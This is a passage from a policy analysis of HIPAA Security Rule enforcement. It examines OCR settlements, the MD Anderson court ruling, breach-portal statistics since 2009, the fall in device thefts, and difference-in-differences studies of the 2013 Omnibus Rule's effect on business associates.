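OCR has made this focus official with its Risk Analysis Initiative, which takes enforcement action against organisations without an adequate analysis. It announced the initiative's first case in October 2024, a $90,000 settlement with an Oklahoma ambulance service after ransomware exposed the data of 14,273 people. The campaign began under the Biden administration and has continued under Trump, according to Healthcare Innovation's *In Breach Settlements, OCR Continues to Call Out Weak Risk Analyses*.

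OCR's enforcement over risk analysis has come in bursts. It announced 16 agreements involving a poor risk analysis between January and August 2025 and then none for six months, according to McDonald Hopkins' *OCR announces 11th and 12th Risk Analysis Initiative enforcement actions*. Four more settlements followed in April 2026. The fourteenth action under the initiative came on 18 June 2026, when the health plan of the retailer Spencer Gifts agreed to pay $450,000 over a 2021 ransomware attack that may have affected 10,023 people, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody.

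The official count leaves out many similar cases. The April settlements all cited a poor risk analysis, but they raised the count by at most one, to the 13 reported in *Ransomware enforcement update* (Connelly, 2026). At the end of July, the hospital group OSF HealthCare agreed to pay $552,250, again partly over its risk analysis. On 29 October, Lehigh Valley Health Network in Pennsylvania settled for $800,000 in a case with the same finding. Even so, the health lawyer Matt Fisher wrote in *Record Access Remains an Issue* (2026) that settlements had slowed significantly over the previous year and a half.

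In 2026 OCR extended the initiative to cover whether organisations act on their risk analysis, as well as whether they write one. According to Sidley's *Risk Analysis in the Crosshairs*, the corrective action plans from April require an organisation to submit its method to OCR, revise the analysis until OCR approves it, write a plan for the risks it found, and reassess every year. One of the four organisations, the benefits administrator Consociate, must also list all its equipment, scan for weaknesses, and hire or assign people to try to break into its systems.

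The economic theory recommends this change because it ties the penalty more closely to the safeguard. But the detailed demands apply only to organisations that OCR has already caught, and only for two years. Other organisations still have to do what is "reasonable and appropriate".

### What a breach costs in penalties

According to HHS (2026), the four April breaches affected more than 427,000 people. The organisations paid a total of $1,165,000, or about $2.72 per affected person. Sidley gives the figures for each organisation, which vary a good deal.

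| Organisation | Breach | People affected | Payment | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional Women's Health Group | 2020 | 37,989 | $320,000 | $8.42 |
| Assured Imaging | 2020 | 244,813 | $375,000 | $1.53 |
| Consociate | Discovered January 2021 | 136,539 | $225,000 | $1.65 |
| Star Group health plan | 2021 | 9,316 | $245,000 | $26.30 |

Assured Imaging exposed 26 times as many people as Star Group and paid about one and a half times as much. The National Law Review reports that the billing company Comstar paid $75,000 after a ransomware attack that affected 585,621 people. That is 13 cents per person, compared with $116 for USR Holdings, which runs support services for health care providers and paid $337,750 for a breach affecting 2,903 people. HIPAA's penalty tiers depend on fault, so payments needn't rise with the number of victims. But this means an organisation holding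 half a million records doesn't face a much larger penalty than one holding a few thousand.

Settlements also come late, and those for the April breaches took five or six years. Heritage Valley Health System, which runs hospitals in Pennsylvania, settled in February 2024 over an incident that OCR began reviewing in October 2017. The managers who decided against a safeguard may have left long before the organisation pays.

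OCR now reviews every large breach, so its closed reviews let us estimate how often one ends in a payment. In 2024 it closed 785 reviews that had started with breach reports, and 12 of them (1.5%) ended in a payment. This leaves out one review that ended in a payment but started with news stories. Two organisations with large breaches also paid after complaints, and adding them gives 14 out of 787, or 1.8%.

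This estimate rests on a few assumptions:

- Each review stands for one large breach. A few reviews concerned small breaches, and four of the 12 payments involved more than one breach report.
- The reviews OCR closed in 2024 are typical. Cases that end in payment take longer, so most of them belong with earlier years. OCR opened between 674 and 773 reviews a year from 2020 to 2023, and comparing 14 payments with the lowest of those figures gives 2.1%.
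- OCR's behaviour in 2024 is a guide to other years. If settlements have slowed since, the odds now are lower.

So about one large breach in 50 or 60 leads to a payment, close to the 2% in the earlier hospital example. But the 13 cases brought in $8.8 million, an average of only about $11,000 across all 797 closed reviews. The hypothetical hospital would buy its $500,000 safeguard only if the expected penalty were at least $6 million per breach, or $1.5 million if OCR could check for the safeguard itself.

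If a hospital has a 20% chance of a breach and would expect an $11,000 fine after one, writing a $20,000 risk analysis would save it only about $2,200 in expected fines. That may help explain why most of the audited organisations didn't have a good risk analysis. In 2016 and 2017 the rule often hadn't produced even the required documents, which is a different problem from the simplest complaint about compliance rules, that they produce documents in place of security.

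Besides any payment to OCR, organisations under review have to answer the agency's questions, usually with lawyers' help, and most have to change something. Breached organisations also face lawsuits. Lehigh Valley's attackers published photographs of patients, some of them very sensitive, and the network settled a class action for $65 million in 2024, about 81 times what it later paid OCR. Fisher (2026) notes in *Ransomware Fallout* that OCR doesn't explain how it sets its amounts, and wonders whether it asked Lehigh Valley for less because the patients had already won so much.

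### A court ruling and a discount

OCR's largest penalties depend on organisations preferring to settle. The University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center went to court instead. In 2012 and 2013 it lost a laptop and two USB drives that held unencrypted data on about 35,000 people. OCR fined it $4.3 million, and an administrative law judge ruled for OCR in June 2018, according to HHS's *Resolution Agreements*. In January 2021 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, threw out the penalty.

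The court read the encryption standard as requiring a mechanism for encrypting data. MD Anderson had one, since it had a policy and gave its staff encryption tools and training in how to use them, so the court found that three unencrypted devices didn't prove a violation. It also held that losing a device is not "disclosure", because an organisation discloses information only by doing something that releases it to an outsider.

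The judges also objected that OCR had imposed penalties inconsistently. It had not penalised another hospital, Cedars-Sinai, after a burglar took an unencrypted laptop with the data of more than 33,000 patients. Finally, the penalty exceeded the statute's yearly cap for that degree of fault. By then HHS had conceded that it could defend no more than $450,000.

The ruling binds only the courts in those three states, but any organisation can cite it in a negotiation. It moves the rule further towards regulating process, because if a policy and a set of tools satisfy the encryption standard, OCR can't use that standard to penalise a hospital whose staff ignore both. According to Sidley, court decisions affecting enforcement were among HHS's reasons for proposing a stricter Security Rule.

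Security settlements became scarce for a while after the ruling. Between mid-January 2021 and mid-July 2022, the only settlement that HHS's list labels as a Security Rule case was for $25,000. The ruling may have contributed, but the pandemic and a change of administration came in the same period, and OCR was putting much of its effort into patients' access to their records.

An amendment to HITECH became law on 5 January 2021, earlier in the same month as the ruling. It requires HHS to consider whether an organisation had "recognized security practices" in place for at least the previous 12 months. These include practices based on the cybersecurity framework of NIST, the US government's standards institute. If an organisation can show that it had them, OCR may reduce its fine, soften settlement terms, or end an audit early and favourably.

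The design is better than a penalty for a missing document, because an organisation can't claim the credit by writing something after the breach and has to show that the practices were in use. But the credit reduces penalties that are already small and unlikely, and shortens audits that hardly ever happen. None of OCR's summaries of its 22 paid cases in 2024 mentions the credit. Perhaps few organisations qualified, or OCR doesn't publicise it, or the organisations that qualified most clearly paid nothing and so don't appear in the summaries.

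### Does a missing risk analysis cause breaches?

OCR found no adequate risk analysis in 14 of the 15 security cases that ended in a payment in 2024, and in all four of the April 2026 settlements. The audits found the same failing in 86% of covered entities drawn at random, so these cases do not show that the missing analysis let the attackers in.

Suppose that 140 of 1,000 organisations have an adequate analysis, the same share as in the audits. If every organisation has a 5% chance of a breach, with or without an adequate analysis, then on average 7 of the 140 and 43 of the other 860 are breached. An investigator who looks only at those 50 will find no adequate analysis in 86% of them, even though having one made no difference. If an adequate analysis instead halves the chance of a breach, an average of 3.5 of the 140 are breached, along with the same 43 of the others, and the figure rises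 to 92%. Among 15 breached organisations, we would expect about 13 without an adequate analysis in the first case and about 14 in the second, so OCR's 14 is compatible with either.

OCR's choice of cases pushes the figure up further. Around 98% of its reviews end without a payment. If a missing risk analysis makes a settlement easier to get, organisations without one will be over-represented among those that pay, even if they are no more common among those breached. Investigators also judge the analysis after the breach, when one that missed the intruder's route will look inadequate even if it seemed thorough beforehand. Organisations usually settle without admitting liability, so nobody tests OCR's finding in a hearing.

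OCR rarely looks at organisations that haven't been breached. Of the 797 reviews it closed in 2024, only 12 began with something other than a breach report. The audits of 41 business associates are an exception, since 32 of them reported no breaches. Of the 41, 34 fell short on risk analysis, so at least 25 had a poor analysis and reported no breach. Some of these may have missed an intrusion, because an organisation that doesn't study its own network is poorly placed to notice one.

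A risk analysis could still have helped in some cases. Children's Hospital Colorado had a breach in 2017 because somebody had switched off multi-factor authentication, the second check after a password, on an email account. A careful review of the hospital's accounts could have caught that. But the case files don't show how many hospitals did such a review and were breached anyway, or how many skipped it and were not breached.

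OCR could in principle use the breach portal to check whether audited organisations with good risk analyses had fewer large breaches afterwards. But only 16 of the 104 passed on risk analysis. If 1% of organisations have a large breach each year, we would expect one or two breaches among those 16 in a decade, too few to detect even a large effect. A useful test would need random audits of thousands of organisations.

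## Breach-portal statistics: what the reports since 2009 show and what they cannot show

OCR has audited only a few hundred organisations, but thousands have reported breaches to it. Its breach portal lists 199 large breaches for 2010 and 805 for 2025. The number of reports depends on what organisations notice, what the law makes them report, and how many of them hold electronic records, as well as on how secure they are, so the increase alone doesn't show that HIPAA doesn't work.

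### How a breach gets onto the portal

If a clinic finds that an outsider has been reading an employee's email that contains patient records, the clinic must presume that this was a breach, according to the HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* for 2024. The exception is when the clinic's own assessment shows a low probability that the data was compromised. That assessment must consider how sensitive the data was, who got in, whether they viewed or took the patient data, and what the clinic has since done to limit the harm.

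A clinic that discovers a breach has 60 days to notify the affected patients, and if there are 500 or more, it must notify HHS at the same time. OCR then checks the report, which can take about two weeks, before adding it to the portal, according to The HIPAA Journal's *October 2025 Healthcare Data Breach Report*. Organisations that haven't finished counting the affected patients often enter 500 or 501 and correct the figure later.

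Breaches at contractors, which HIPAA calls business associates, are harder to count. The contractor must tell its clients, and each client decides whether to report the breach itself or let the contractor do it, so one attack can produce one entry or dozens. After ransomware hit Eye Care Leaders, an electronic health records supplier, at least 39 of its clients appeared on the portal separately, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Healthcare Data Breach Statistics*.

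The portal does not list breaches affecting fewer than 500 people, for which OCR publishes only summary figures. OCR received 74,299 reports of these smaller breaches in 2024. They accounted for 99% of the breaches reported for that year but only 0.14% of the people affected. Most involved unauthorised access or disclosure, such as test results sent to the wrong patient or an employee looking up a relative's records.

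If a stolen clinic laptop was encrypted by a method HHS accepts, the theft does not appear in the portal, because clinics must report only breaches of "unsecured" data.

The portal also misses breaches that organisations don't notice or don't report. *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals, Clinics, and Other Health Care* (Neprash, McGlave and colleagues, 2022) used news stories, company statements and criminals' forums, as well as the portal, to identify 374 ransomware attacks on care providers between 2016 and 2021. Of these, 84 (22.5%) were missing from the portal. Some may have affected fewer than 500 people, and some organisations may have been unsure whether they had to report an attack that locked their data without taking it. The true share missing is probably higher, because the study couldn't count attacks that left no public record. Data theft that doesn't lock records is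 presumably missing even more often, because hospitals are less likely to notice it.

### The yearly counts

The number of breaches in the table comes from The HIPAA Journal, a trade publication that regularly downloads OCR's data, and reflects the portal as of 10 October 2026. The hacking shares for 2010 to 2024 come from Ignatovski (2026), *Business Associates’ Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches*. "Hacking" here includes other computer incidents, which OCR puts in the same category. The numbers of people affected up to 2022 come from Jiang, Ross and Bai (2025), *Ransomware Attacks and Data Breaches in US Health Care Systems*, and the later numbers come from The HIPAA Journal's *Largest Healthcare Data Breaches of 2025*.

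| Year of report | Large breaches | Share from hacking | People affected (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 199 | 4% | 6 |
| 2011 | 200 | 8% | 13 |
| 2012 | 218 | 5% | 3 |
| 2013 | 277 | 10% | 7 |
| 2014 | 314 | 11% | 19 |
| 2015 | 270 | 21% | 112 |
| 2016 | 328 | 35% | 17 |
| 2017 | 358 | 42% | 5 |
| 2018 | 369 | 45% | 15 |
| 2019 | 511 | 61% | 45 |
| 2020 | 663 | 69% | 35 |
| 2021 | 715 | 76% | 60 |
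| 2022 | 718 | 79% | 58 |
| 2023 | 745 | 81% | 183 |
| 2024 | 741 | 81% | 290 |
| 2025 | 805 | over 80% | 140 |

The number of reports each year nearly doubled between 2018 and 2021, levelled off for three years and then reached a record in 2025. Hacking accounts for more than the whole increase since 2010. In Ignatovski's data, reports of other kinds of breach rose from 191 in 2010 to a peak of 279 in 2014, then fell to 138 by 2023.

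Jiang and colleagues looked at how much of the hacking was ransomware. OCR's form has no question about ransomware, so they read the descriptions of 6,468 breaches reported between October 2009 and October 2024, and searched the web for details of cases that OCR was still investigating, looking for ransom demands, locked systems and the names of known gangs. Ransomware cases rose from none in 2010 to 222 in 2021, or 31% of that year's large breaches, and then fell to 61 in the first ten months of 2024, or 11%.

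That fall is hard to interpret, because the researchers would find less ransomware if victims had become less willing to mention it. Jiang and colleagues point out that victims are reluctant to disclose ransom payments, and the editor of The HIPAA Journal has noted a growing tendency for organisations not to give the cause of a breach, according to Healthcare Innovation's *2025 Healthcare Data Breach Report Highlights Decline and Emerging Trends* (2026). The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026) cites an FBI count of 460 ransomware attacks on health care in 2025. That count isn't limited to breaches of 500 or more people, so it isn't directly comparable with the portal figure, but the gap is large enough to suggest that ransomware hasn't declined as much as the portal data imply.

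### Change Healthcare

The largest health data breach on record happened in February 2024, when a ransomware gang attacked the claims clearinghouse Change Healthcare. The attack disrupted care across the country and exposed the data of about 192.7 million people, more than half the US population. The company's final notification came in October 2025, twenty months after the attack, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2025 Data Breach Report* (2026).

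The largest breach reported in 2024 accounts for two-thirds of the people affected by all the large breaches reported that year. In the published totals, the number of people affected fell by 52% from 2024 to 2025, but the fall is only 20% if we leave out the largest breach in each year. Without those breaches, the totals are about 168 million for 2023, 97 million for 2024 and 77 million for 2025. That makes 2024 better than 2023, whereas in the published totals it is much worse.

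Jiang and colleagues' results also depend on the size of the Change Healthcare breach. They found that ransomware accounted for 39% of all records affected since 2010 and 69% of those affected in 2024. They counted 100 million people for Change Healthcare, the figure available when they wrote. Using 192.7 million raises those shares to about 46% and 80%.

The totals of people affected count the same people repeatedly. The HIPAA Journal's total for 2009 to 2025 is just over a billion, about three times the US population. Ignatovski found that the largest 1% of breaches accounted for 55.5% of the people affected, even in a dataset that seems to leave out Change Healthcare. The number of breaches is therefore more useful than the number of people for judging a rule that applies to hundreds of thousands of organisations, because a few dozen very large breaches account for most of the people.

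### Why the figures keep changing

The number of breaches also changes, though less. The table gives successive figures for 2025. The first row combines a count from Becker's *Healthcare data breaches over 14 years* with a total from TechTarget's *10 largest healthcare data breaches reported to OCR in 2025*. The early 2026 figures come from Healthcare Innovation and the later ones from The HIPAA Journal.

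| Portal data as of | Large breaches reported in 2025 | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | 546 | more than 35 million |
| Early 2026 | 709 | 61.6 million |
| June 2026 | 772 | 139.7 million |
| October 2026 | 805 | no newer total |

Figures from early 2026 suggested that breaches had fallen by 4.3% from the year before, but the June figures showed a rise of 4.2% and the October figures a rise of 8.6%.

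This is partly because the federal government shut down for 43 days from 1 October 2025, and OCR added nothing to the portal in that time. In June 2026 it was still adding breaches from March. Revisions to old entries have a larger effect on the number of people affected. Conduent, which does back-office work for insurers and government agencies, reported in October 2025 that a breach had affected 42,616 people. It later told Texas that 15.5 million people were affected in that state alone, and in mid-2026 it gave OCR a total of 62.2 million. That revision accounts for most of the jump between early 2026 and June. The insurer Aflac first reported a placeholder of 500 people and later 13.9 million.

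Counts for 2024 differ for other reasons. OCR received 742 reports of large breaches that year, but its report to Congress gives 663 because it includes only breaches that happened or ended in 2024. Jiang and colleagues count 566 because their data end on 31 October.

Ignatovski counts 535 reports for 2024 but only 178 for 2025, although he collected reports up to 30 December 2025, when the portal already listed more than 500 for that year. He attributes the low 2025 figure to delays in reporting and posting. More probably, he used only one of the portal's two lists, the archive, which leaves out cases from the last 24 months that OCR is still investigating. The HIPAA Journal warns that this division complicates research, and notes that OCR also offers a full list. Ignatovski's counts match the others almost exactly up to 2023 and fall short only for the last 24 months, as we would expect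 if he had used the archive alone. That would also explain why his total of 638 million people is too small to include Change Healthcare. His hacking shares still agree closely with those of OCR and of Jiang and colleagues.

### What a rising count means for HIPAA

The number of large breaches on the portal in a given year is roughly

N × r × s,

where N is the number of organisations that hold electronic data on at least 500 people, r is the chance that such an organisation has a large breach during the year, and s is the share of those breaches that organisations detect and report. A security rule is meant to lower r. The portal gives only the product of all three.

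N has grown since 2010, as HITECH paid hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic records. Electronic records also make a given breach more likely to pass the 500-person threshold, because an intruder on a clinic's server may reach the records of every patient the clinic has ever treated, while a burglar can carry away only a limited number of paper files.

Organisations have probably also become better at noticing intruders, which raises s. The HIPAA Journal notes that many hacks between 2014 and 2018 went undetected for months or even years, and that the very low numbers for the early years may partly reflect hacks that nobody noticed. The Security Rule requires log reviews, and if these work as intended, one of their first effects should be to increase the number of reported breaches. OCR found in 2024 that some organisations still looked at their logs only after an incident, or never.

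Organisations also report more kinds of event. *Patient Health Record Protection Beyond the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act* (Subramanian, Sengupta and Xu, 2024) notes that the 2013 Omnibus Rule changed the test for what counts as a breach. The rule also encouraged organisations to use the exemption for encrypted data, which would lower the count. More recently, hospitals and insurers have reported breaches caused by tracking tools on their own websites. In 2025, Blue Shield of California reported a breach affecting up to 4.7 million people that involved no break-in. Its Google Analytics settings had shared members' data with Google's advertising service for almost three years.

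Digitisation and better detection happen gradually, so they can't plausibly explain why the number of hacking reports more than tripled between 2018 and 2021, from 165 to 546. The main cause was probably that more criminals were attacking health care, and ransomware let them extort any hospital that needed its systems back, without having to find a buyer for the data.

More attackers would raise r even if every hospital's defences were improving. But this only partly excuses the organisations and their regulator, because the Security Rule requires organisations to respond to the risks they face. OCR reported that in 2024 it often found that organisations had added multi-factor authentication or a similar safeguard only after an intruder had used an employee's stolen password, even though such attacks were not new.

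#### An example in which the count rises and the risk falls

Suppose that in 2010, 100,000 organisations held enough electronic records to have a large breach, and each had a 1% chance of one that year. We would expect about 1,000 breaches. If organisations detected and reported a fifth of them, the portal would list about 200.

Suppose that by 2025 there are 200,000 such organisations, each with a 0.8% chance of a large breach, for a total of 1,600 breaches. If organisations now detect and report half of them, the portal lists 800. The reported count has quadrupled, as it has in reality, but each organisation's risk has fallen by a fifth. If criminals also attack each organisation twice as often as in 2010, the chance that an attack succeeds has fallen by 60%.

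If the number of organisations and the share of breaches reported had instead stayed the same, a fourfold rise in the count would mean that the risk to each organisation had risen from 1% to 4%. The risk has fallen only if the product of those two figures has grown more than fourfold. We can't rule out growth that large, because nobody knows how many breaches went unreported in 2010. The portal doesn't record the size of an organisation, how much data it holds or what safeguards it uses, so researchers can't work out the risk from the portal alone.

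The same uncertainty affects arguments in HIPAA's favour. The number of reported breaches hardly changed between 2021 and 2024, which could mean that defences had caught up with attackers or that organisations were reporting a smaller share of attacks. Neprash and colleagues found that about a fifth of ransomware attacks were missing from the portal in both 2016 and 2021, but nobody has published a comparable figure for later years.

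### The fall in theft

The clearest improvement in these data is in theft. The 2010 figures below come from Ignatovski and the 2024 figures from OCR's report to Congress.

| Cause of large breach | 2010 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | 135 (68%) | 16 (2%) |
| Hacking | 8 (4%) | 534 (81%) |
| Everything else | 56 (28%) | 113 (17%) |

Theft's share of reported breaches would have fallen anyway as hacking grew, but the number of thefts also fell by 88%. The remaining thefts are small. The largest in 2024 was of a mobile phone with data on 11,435 people, whereas a 2013 theft from Advocate Medical Group in Illinois exposed the data of 4 million.

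The exemption for encrypted data offers a simple explanation. A hospital that loses an unencrypted laptop with 5,000 patients' records has to write to all 5,000, tell the local news media and answer OCR's questions. It would have to do none of this if the laptop had been encrypted. Before the notification duty, hospitals had less to gain from encryption because few outsiders would have heard about the theft. The exemption also avoids the difficulty OCR faces in enforcing the Security Rule, because OCR doesn't have to decide whether encryption was reasonable for that hospital.

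The portal doesn't show whether thieves are stealing fewer laptops overall or only fewer unencrypted ones. This makes little difference to patients, because either way fewer strangers have their records. The harder question is whether the reporting exemption for encrypted data caused the decline.

The timing gives some support to the idea that exempting encrypted data from breach notification reduced thefts. Most organisations had to consider encryption under the Security Rule from April 2005, but that was evidently not enough, since theft still caused two-thirds of large breaches five years later. The exemption came with the notification duty in 2009, and the number of thefts fell in the following years. But HITECH raised HIPAA's fines at the same time, so the decline can't be credited to the exemption alone.

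Technology could also have caused much of the fall without the law. The HIPAA Journal credits encryption, better tracking of devices, and the move to cloud storage, which leaves less data on a laptop to steal. Phone and laptop makers also began turning encryption on by default in many products, so some people may have encrypted their patients' data without knowing about the exemption.

Comparing laptops with paper, which cannot be encrypted, helps separate the effect of encryption from a general decline in theft. Ignatovski's data contain 375 breaches involving laptops and 864 involving paper or film, or about 23 and 53 a year. In 2024 OCR's figures were 9 for laptops, about 60% below average, and 34 for paper, about 35% below. That fits the encryption explanation, but laptop breaches would also have fallen more than paper breaches if organisations had moved their files to the cloud. These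 figures also include losses and misdirected documents, not just thefts. The full portal data would allow a better test, which would follow stolen laptops and stolen paper year by year.

Data from other industries give less support to HIPAA in particular. The nonprofit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse collects breach notices from state agencies and HHS. Its *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) found 1,969 breaches across all sectors in the first half of 2026, of which only 30, or 2%, involved physical documents, portable devices or payment cards. Theft is therefore rare in industries that HIPAA has never covered, although one notice in three doesn't give the cause of the breach. This is evidence against crediting the Security Rule, but not strong evidence against crediting the exemption, because state notification laws typically exempt encrypted data too, as Thaw observed, so businesses outside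 health care had the same incentive to encrypt.

The exemption for encrypted data probably contributed to the fall in theft, alongside the change in how people store data. It seems a more likely cause than the Security Rule's duty to consider encryption, which had been in force for years with little visible effect. Neither provision could do much about hacking. Disk encryption protects a laptop from a thief who doesn't have the password, but an intruder who logs in as an employee can read the same records the employee can.

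### Comparing health care with other sectors

In raw counts, health care has more breaches than finance or retail. If HIPAA made health care safer, we might expect it to have fewer breaches than industries with lighter rules. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse counted 509 breaches in health care in the first half of 2026, compared with 350 in finance and 56 in retail. In the FBI's figures for 2025, health care had 642 ransomware attacks and data breaches, and finance, the next highest sector, had 447.

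We can't learn much about the rules from these numbers. HHS publishes large health care breaches from every state, but there is no equivalent national list for shops or law firms. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found that only 21 states publish the breach notices they receive, so a retailer's breach in another state may not appear at all, while a large breach at a clinic there would. Finance is also a poor example of a lightly regulated industry, since federal law imposes security rules on banks too. John Riggi, the hospital association's cybersecurity adviser, argues that criminals single out health care because they hope disrupting patient care will bring a big payout. If so, hospitals would be attacked more often under any rule. None of these sources gives the number of organisations in each sector, so we can't turn the counts into rates.

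Comparing trends avoids some of these problems, because constant differences in reporting cancel out. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse found 10% fewer breaches across all sectors in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025. The HIPAA Journal found 9.5% fewer large health care breaches in the first four months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. Late reports will probably shrink both declines, and health care makes up about a quarter of the first count. Still, the declines are similar enough to suggest that yearly changes in the count depend more on something common to all industries, such as the activity of criminal gangs or delays in publication, than on anything specific to HIPAA.

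A longer comparison would need figures from before the Security Rule took effect, but the portal's first entries date from October 2009, more than four years after most organisations had to comply.

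## Before-and-after studies: did breaches fall when a security rule took effect?

The breach portal starts too late to test the original Security Rule, but it covers the rule's extension to contractors. The Omnibus Rule required these contractors, known as business associates, to comply from 23 September 2013, four years after the portal's first entries. Hospitals and insurers were already liable. If direct liability makes organisations more careful, contractors should have had fewer breaches after 2013 than they would have had without the extension.

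Researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the rule, and they commonly use one of two methods. *Difference-in-differences* compares two groups before and after a rule that applies to only one of them:

effect = (regulated group after − before) − (comparison group after − before).

The subtraction is meant to remove the effects of anything that affected both groups, such as a wave of ransomware. It works if the groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule and the rule had no effect on the comparison group.

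An *interrupted time series* uses monthly figures from before and after a rule took effect. The researcher fits a line to the earlier months, extends it past that date, and measures how far the later figures depart from it. The figures may jump on that date, or start rising or falling at a different rate. The method assumes that the old trend would have continued without the rule and that nothing else affecting the figures changed at the same time. To reduce the risk of mistaking another change for the rule's effect, researchers can apply the method to the gap between a group the rule covers and one it doesn't.

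### Business associates after 2013

Yaraghi and Gopal (2018) used both methods in *The Milbank Quarterly*, a health policy journal. They concluded that the Omnibus Rule had prevented 180 breaches at business associates by August 2017, which could have affected nearly 18 million people. *Profiles in patient privacy protection*, a version they published with the Brookings Institution, contains the detailed tables. It uses data up to January 2017 and estimates that the rule prevented 165 breaches.

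| Large breaches per month | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business associates | 3.57 | 2.84 | −0.73 |
| Covered entities | 13.27 | 22.57 | +9.30 |

Subtracting the change among covered entities from the change among business associates gives a reduction of 10.03 breaches a month, but 93% of that comes from the rise among covered entities. The fall among business associates is small enough to be chance, given how much their monthly numbers varied.

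The method assumes that without the rule, business associates would also have had 9.30 more breaches a month. That would have more than tripled their rate, from 3.57 to about 12.9, while covered entities' breaches rose by 70%. If business associates' breaches had instead risen by the same 70%, they would have had about 6.1 a month.

| Assumption about business associates without the rule | Expected breaches per month | Actual | Prevented per month | Prevented over 40 months |
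|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same increase in number as covered entities | 12.9 | 2.84 | 10.0 | about 400 |
| Same percentage increase as covered entities | 6.1 | 2.84 | 3.2 | about 130 |

The percentage version is more plausible for groups of such different sizes. If criminals doubled their attacks on every kind of organisation, a group with 13 breaches a month would gain 13 and a group with 4 would gain 4. The months before the rule also fit it better. In Yaraghi and Gopal's fitted lines, covered entities start at 9.9 breaches a month and add 0.138 each month, or 1.4% of the starting level. Business associates start at 2.5 and add 0.039, or 1.5%. Breaches were growing at about the same percentage rate in both groups, but covered entities were adding more than three times as many each month.

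The estimate of 165 comes from the interrupted time series, which Yaraghi and Gopal applied to covered entities' breaches minus business associates'. Their model is

gap = a + b × t + c × after + d × (months since the rule),

where t counts months from October 2009, and "after" is 0 before the compliance deadline and 1 from then on. The old trend in the gap is b, the jump at the deadline is c, and the change in the trend is d. If the gap widens faster than the old trend predicts, the method credits the rule with the difference.

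The estimate of c is 2.24 breaches a month, but the margin of error is so wide that the true value could easily be zero. The estimate of d is 0.158, which is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. If the start date is moved to March 2013, when the rule formally took effect, d becomes significant at 5%. With a start date of January 2013, when HHS announced the rule, d is again significant only at 10%.

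The best evidence for the rule comes from the separate trend lines that Yaraghi and Gopal fitted to each group. After the deadline, the covered entities' trend hardly changed, while the business associates' trend went from rising slightly to falling by about 0.15 breaches each month, so that change can't come from the comparison group. But the business associates' fitted line falls from almost six breaches a month in autumn 2013 to about zero by January 2017, which would mean that they had all but stopped having large breaches.

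The figure of nearly 18 million people is less reliable than the number of breaches. In the Brookings version, Yaraghi and Gopal multiplied 165 breaches by 102,563, the average number of people affected by a business associate's breach. A few very large breaches raise that average. Ignatovski found that the median breach involving a business associate affected 4,483 people. At that size, 165 breaches would affect about 740,000.

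### Who filed the report

Yaraghi and Gopal assume that the Omnibus Rule didn't affect covered entities. But it also changed the test for a reportable breach, for hospitals as well as contractors, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) noted. The new test presumes that an improper disclosure is a breach, which may be part of the reason covered entities' reports jumped by 3.75 a month at the compliance deadline. Yaraghi and Gopal attributed the jump to factors other than the rule and assumed that contractors would have had a similar one.

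A more serious problem is that either a contractor or its client can report the contractor's breach to the portal. Yaraghi and Gopal count 279 breaches among business associates up to January 2017. Ignatovski counts 395 to the end of 2016, including breaches that a hospital or insurer reported and marked as involving a business associate. Much of the difference comes after the rule. The fitted line implies only about 10 breaches at business associates in 2016, whereas Ignatovski counts 68.

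Clients presumably reported most of the other breaches, which would put those breaches in Yaraghi and Gopal's comparison group. Each such report widens the gap between the groups by two, because it is missing from one group's count and added to the other's. Ignatovski's yearly figures allow a comparison of the three full years before 2013 with the three after it, regardless of who filed the report.

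| Large breaches reported | 2010–2012 | 2014–2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving a business associate | 131 | 194 | +48% |
| All others | 486 | 718 | +48% |

Breaches involving contractors rose by the same percentage as other breaches, so the rule had no visible effect on this measure. A difference-in-differences estimate based on absolute counts would still imply that the rule prevented 169 breaches, because breaches involving contractors rose by only 63 while the others rose by 232.

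This comparison could understate the rule's effect. The organisation filing the report decides whether to mark a business associate as involved, and Ignatovski warns that the 2013 rule changed how the portal records this. If hospitals became more likely to mark one as involved after 2013, the later count is too high relative to the earlier one. Researchers could check by looking for contractors' names in the descriptions of individual breaches. Until someone does, we can't tell how much of the fall in contractors' own reports came from fewer breaches and how much from a change in who reported them. The estimate of 180 prevented breaches is probably much too high, but a modest effect remains possible.

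Ignatovski's own analysis, published in October 2026, covers 6,612 breaches over a longer period and uses shares instead of counts. Business associates were involved in 22.1% of the breaches reported from 2009 to 2013, 20.9% of those from 2014 to 2019, and 36.6% of those from 2020 to 2025. Moving 2013 into the second period or leaving it out barely changes the first two figures. His data are missing many reports from 2024 and 2025, but the share for 2020 to 2023 alone is 37.0%.

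The contractors' share can stay flat even if the rule works, for instance if contractors and hospitals both become safer. It can also rise because hospitals are giving contractors more data, even if each contractor is no more likely to be hacked. Ignatovski couldn't measure how much data contractors held. The jump from 23% in 2019 to 40% in 2020 may also be partly due to attacks on single contractors that led dozens of their clients to file reports. He concludes that there was no detectable reduction after the rule, but accepts that the increase might have been steeper without it.

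He suggests that the rule might have done little because it made contractors liable without specifying safeguards, because a contract can promise security that nobody has installed, and because OCR has taken few cases against contractors directly. He writes in his abstract that these breaches account for 48.8% of all the people affected, but his totals, 285.7 million out of 637.8 million, give 44.8%.

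Subramanian and colleagues also used difference-in-differences and found no effect from the Omnibus Rule. However, they compared states whose laws are stricter than HIPAA with states that rely on HIPAA alone, and the Omnibus Rule applied in both. Their abstract refers to "breach rates", but they measured the number of people affected per breach. A rule that halved the number of breaches everywhere could leave their result unchanged.

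### Four rules and one fall in breaches

Grindal, in *What Work?* (2021), tested four policies using an interrupted time series of the breach reports that companies must file with state governments. The policies were HITECH, a Massachusetts data security law, the Federal Trade Commission's action against the hotel company Wyndham, and a cybersecurity regulation from the New York Department of Financial Services, which oversees banks and insurers. He allowed for the policies' implementation phases and for differences in reporting requirements. The first three had no visible effect. New York's regulation was followed by about 27 fewer breaches in the next year.

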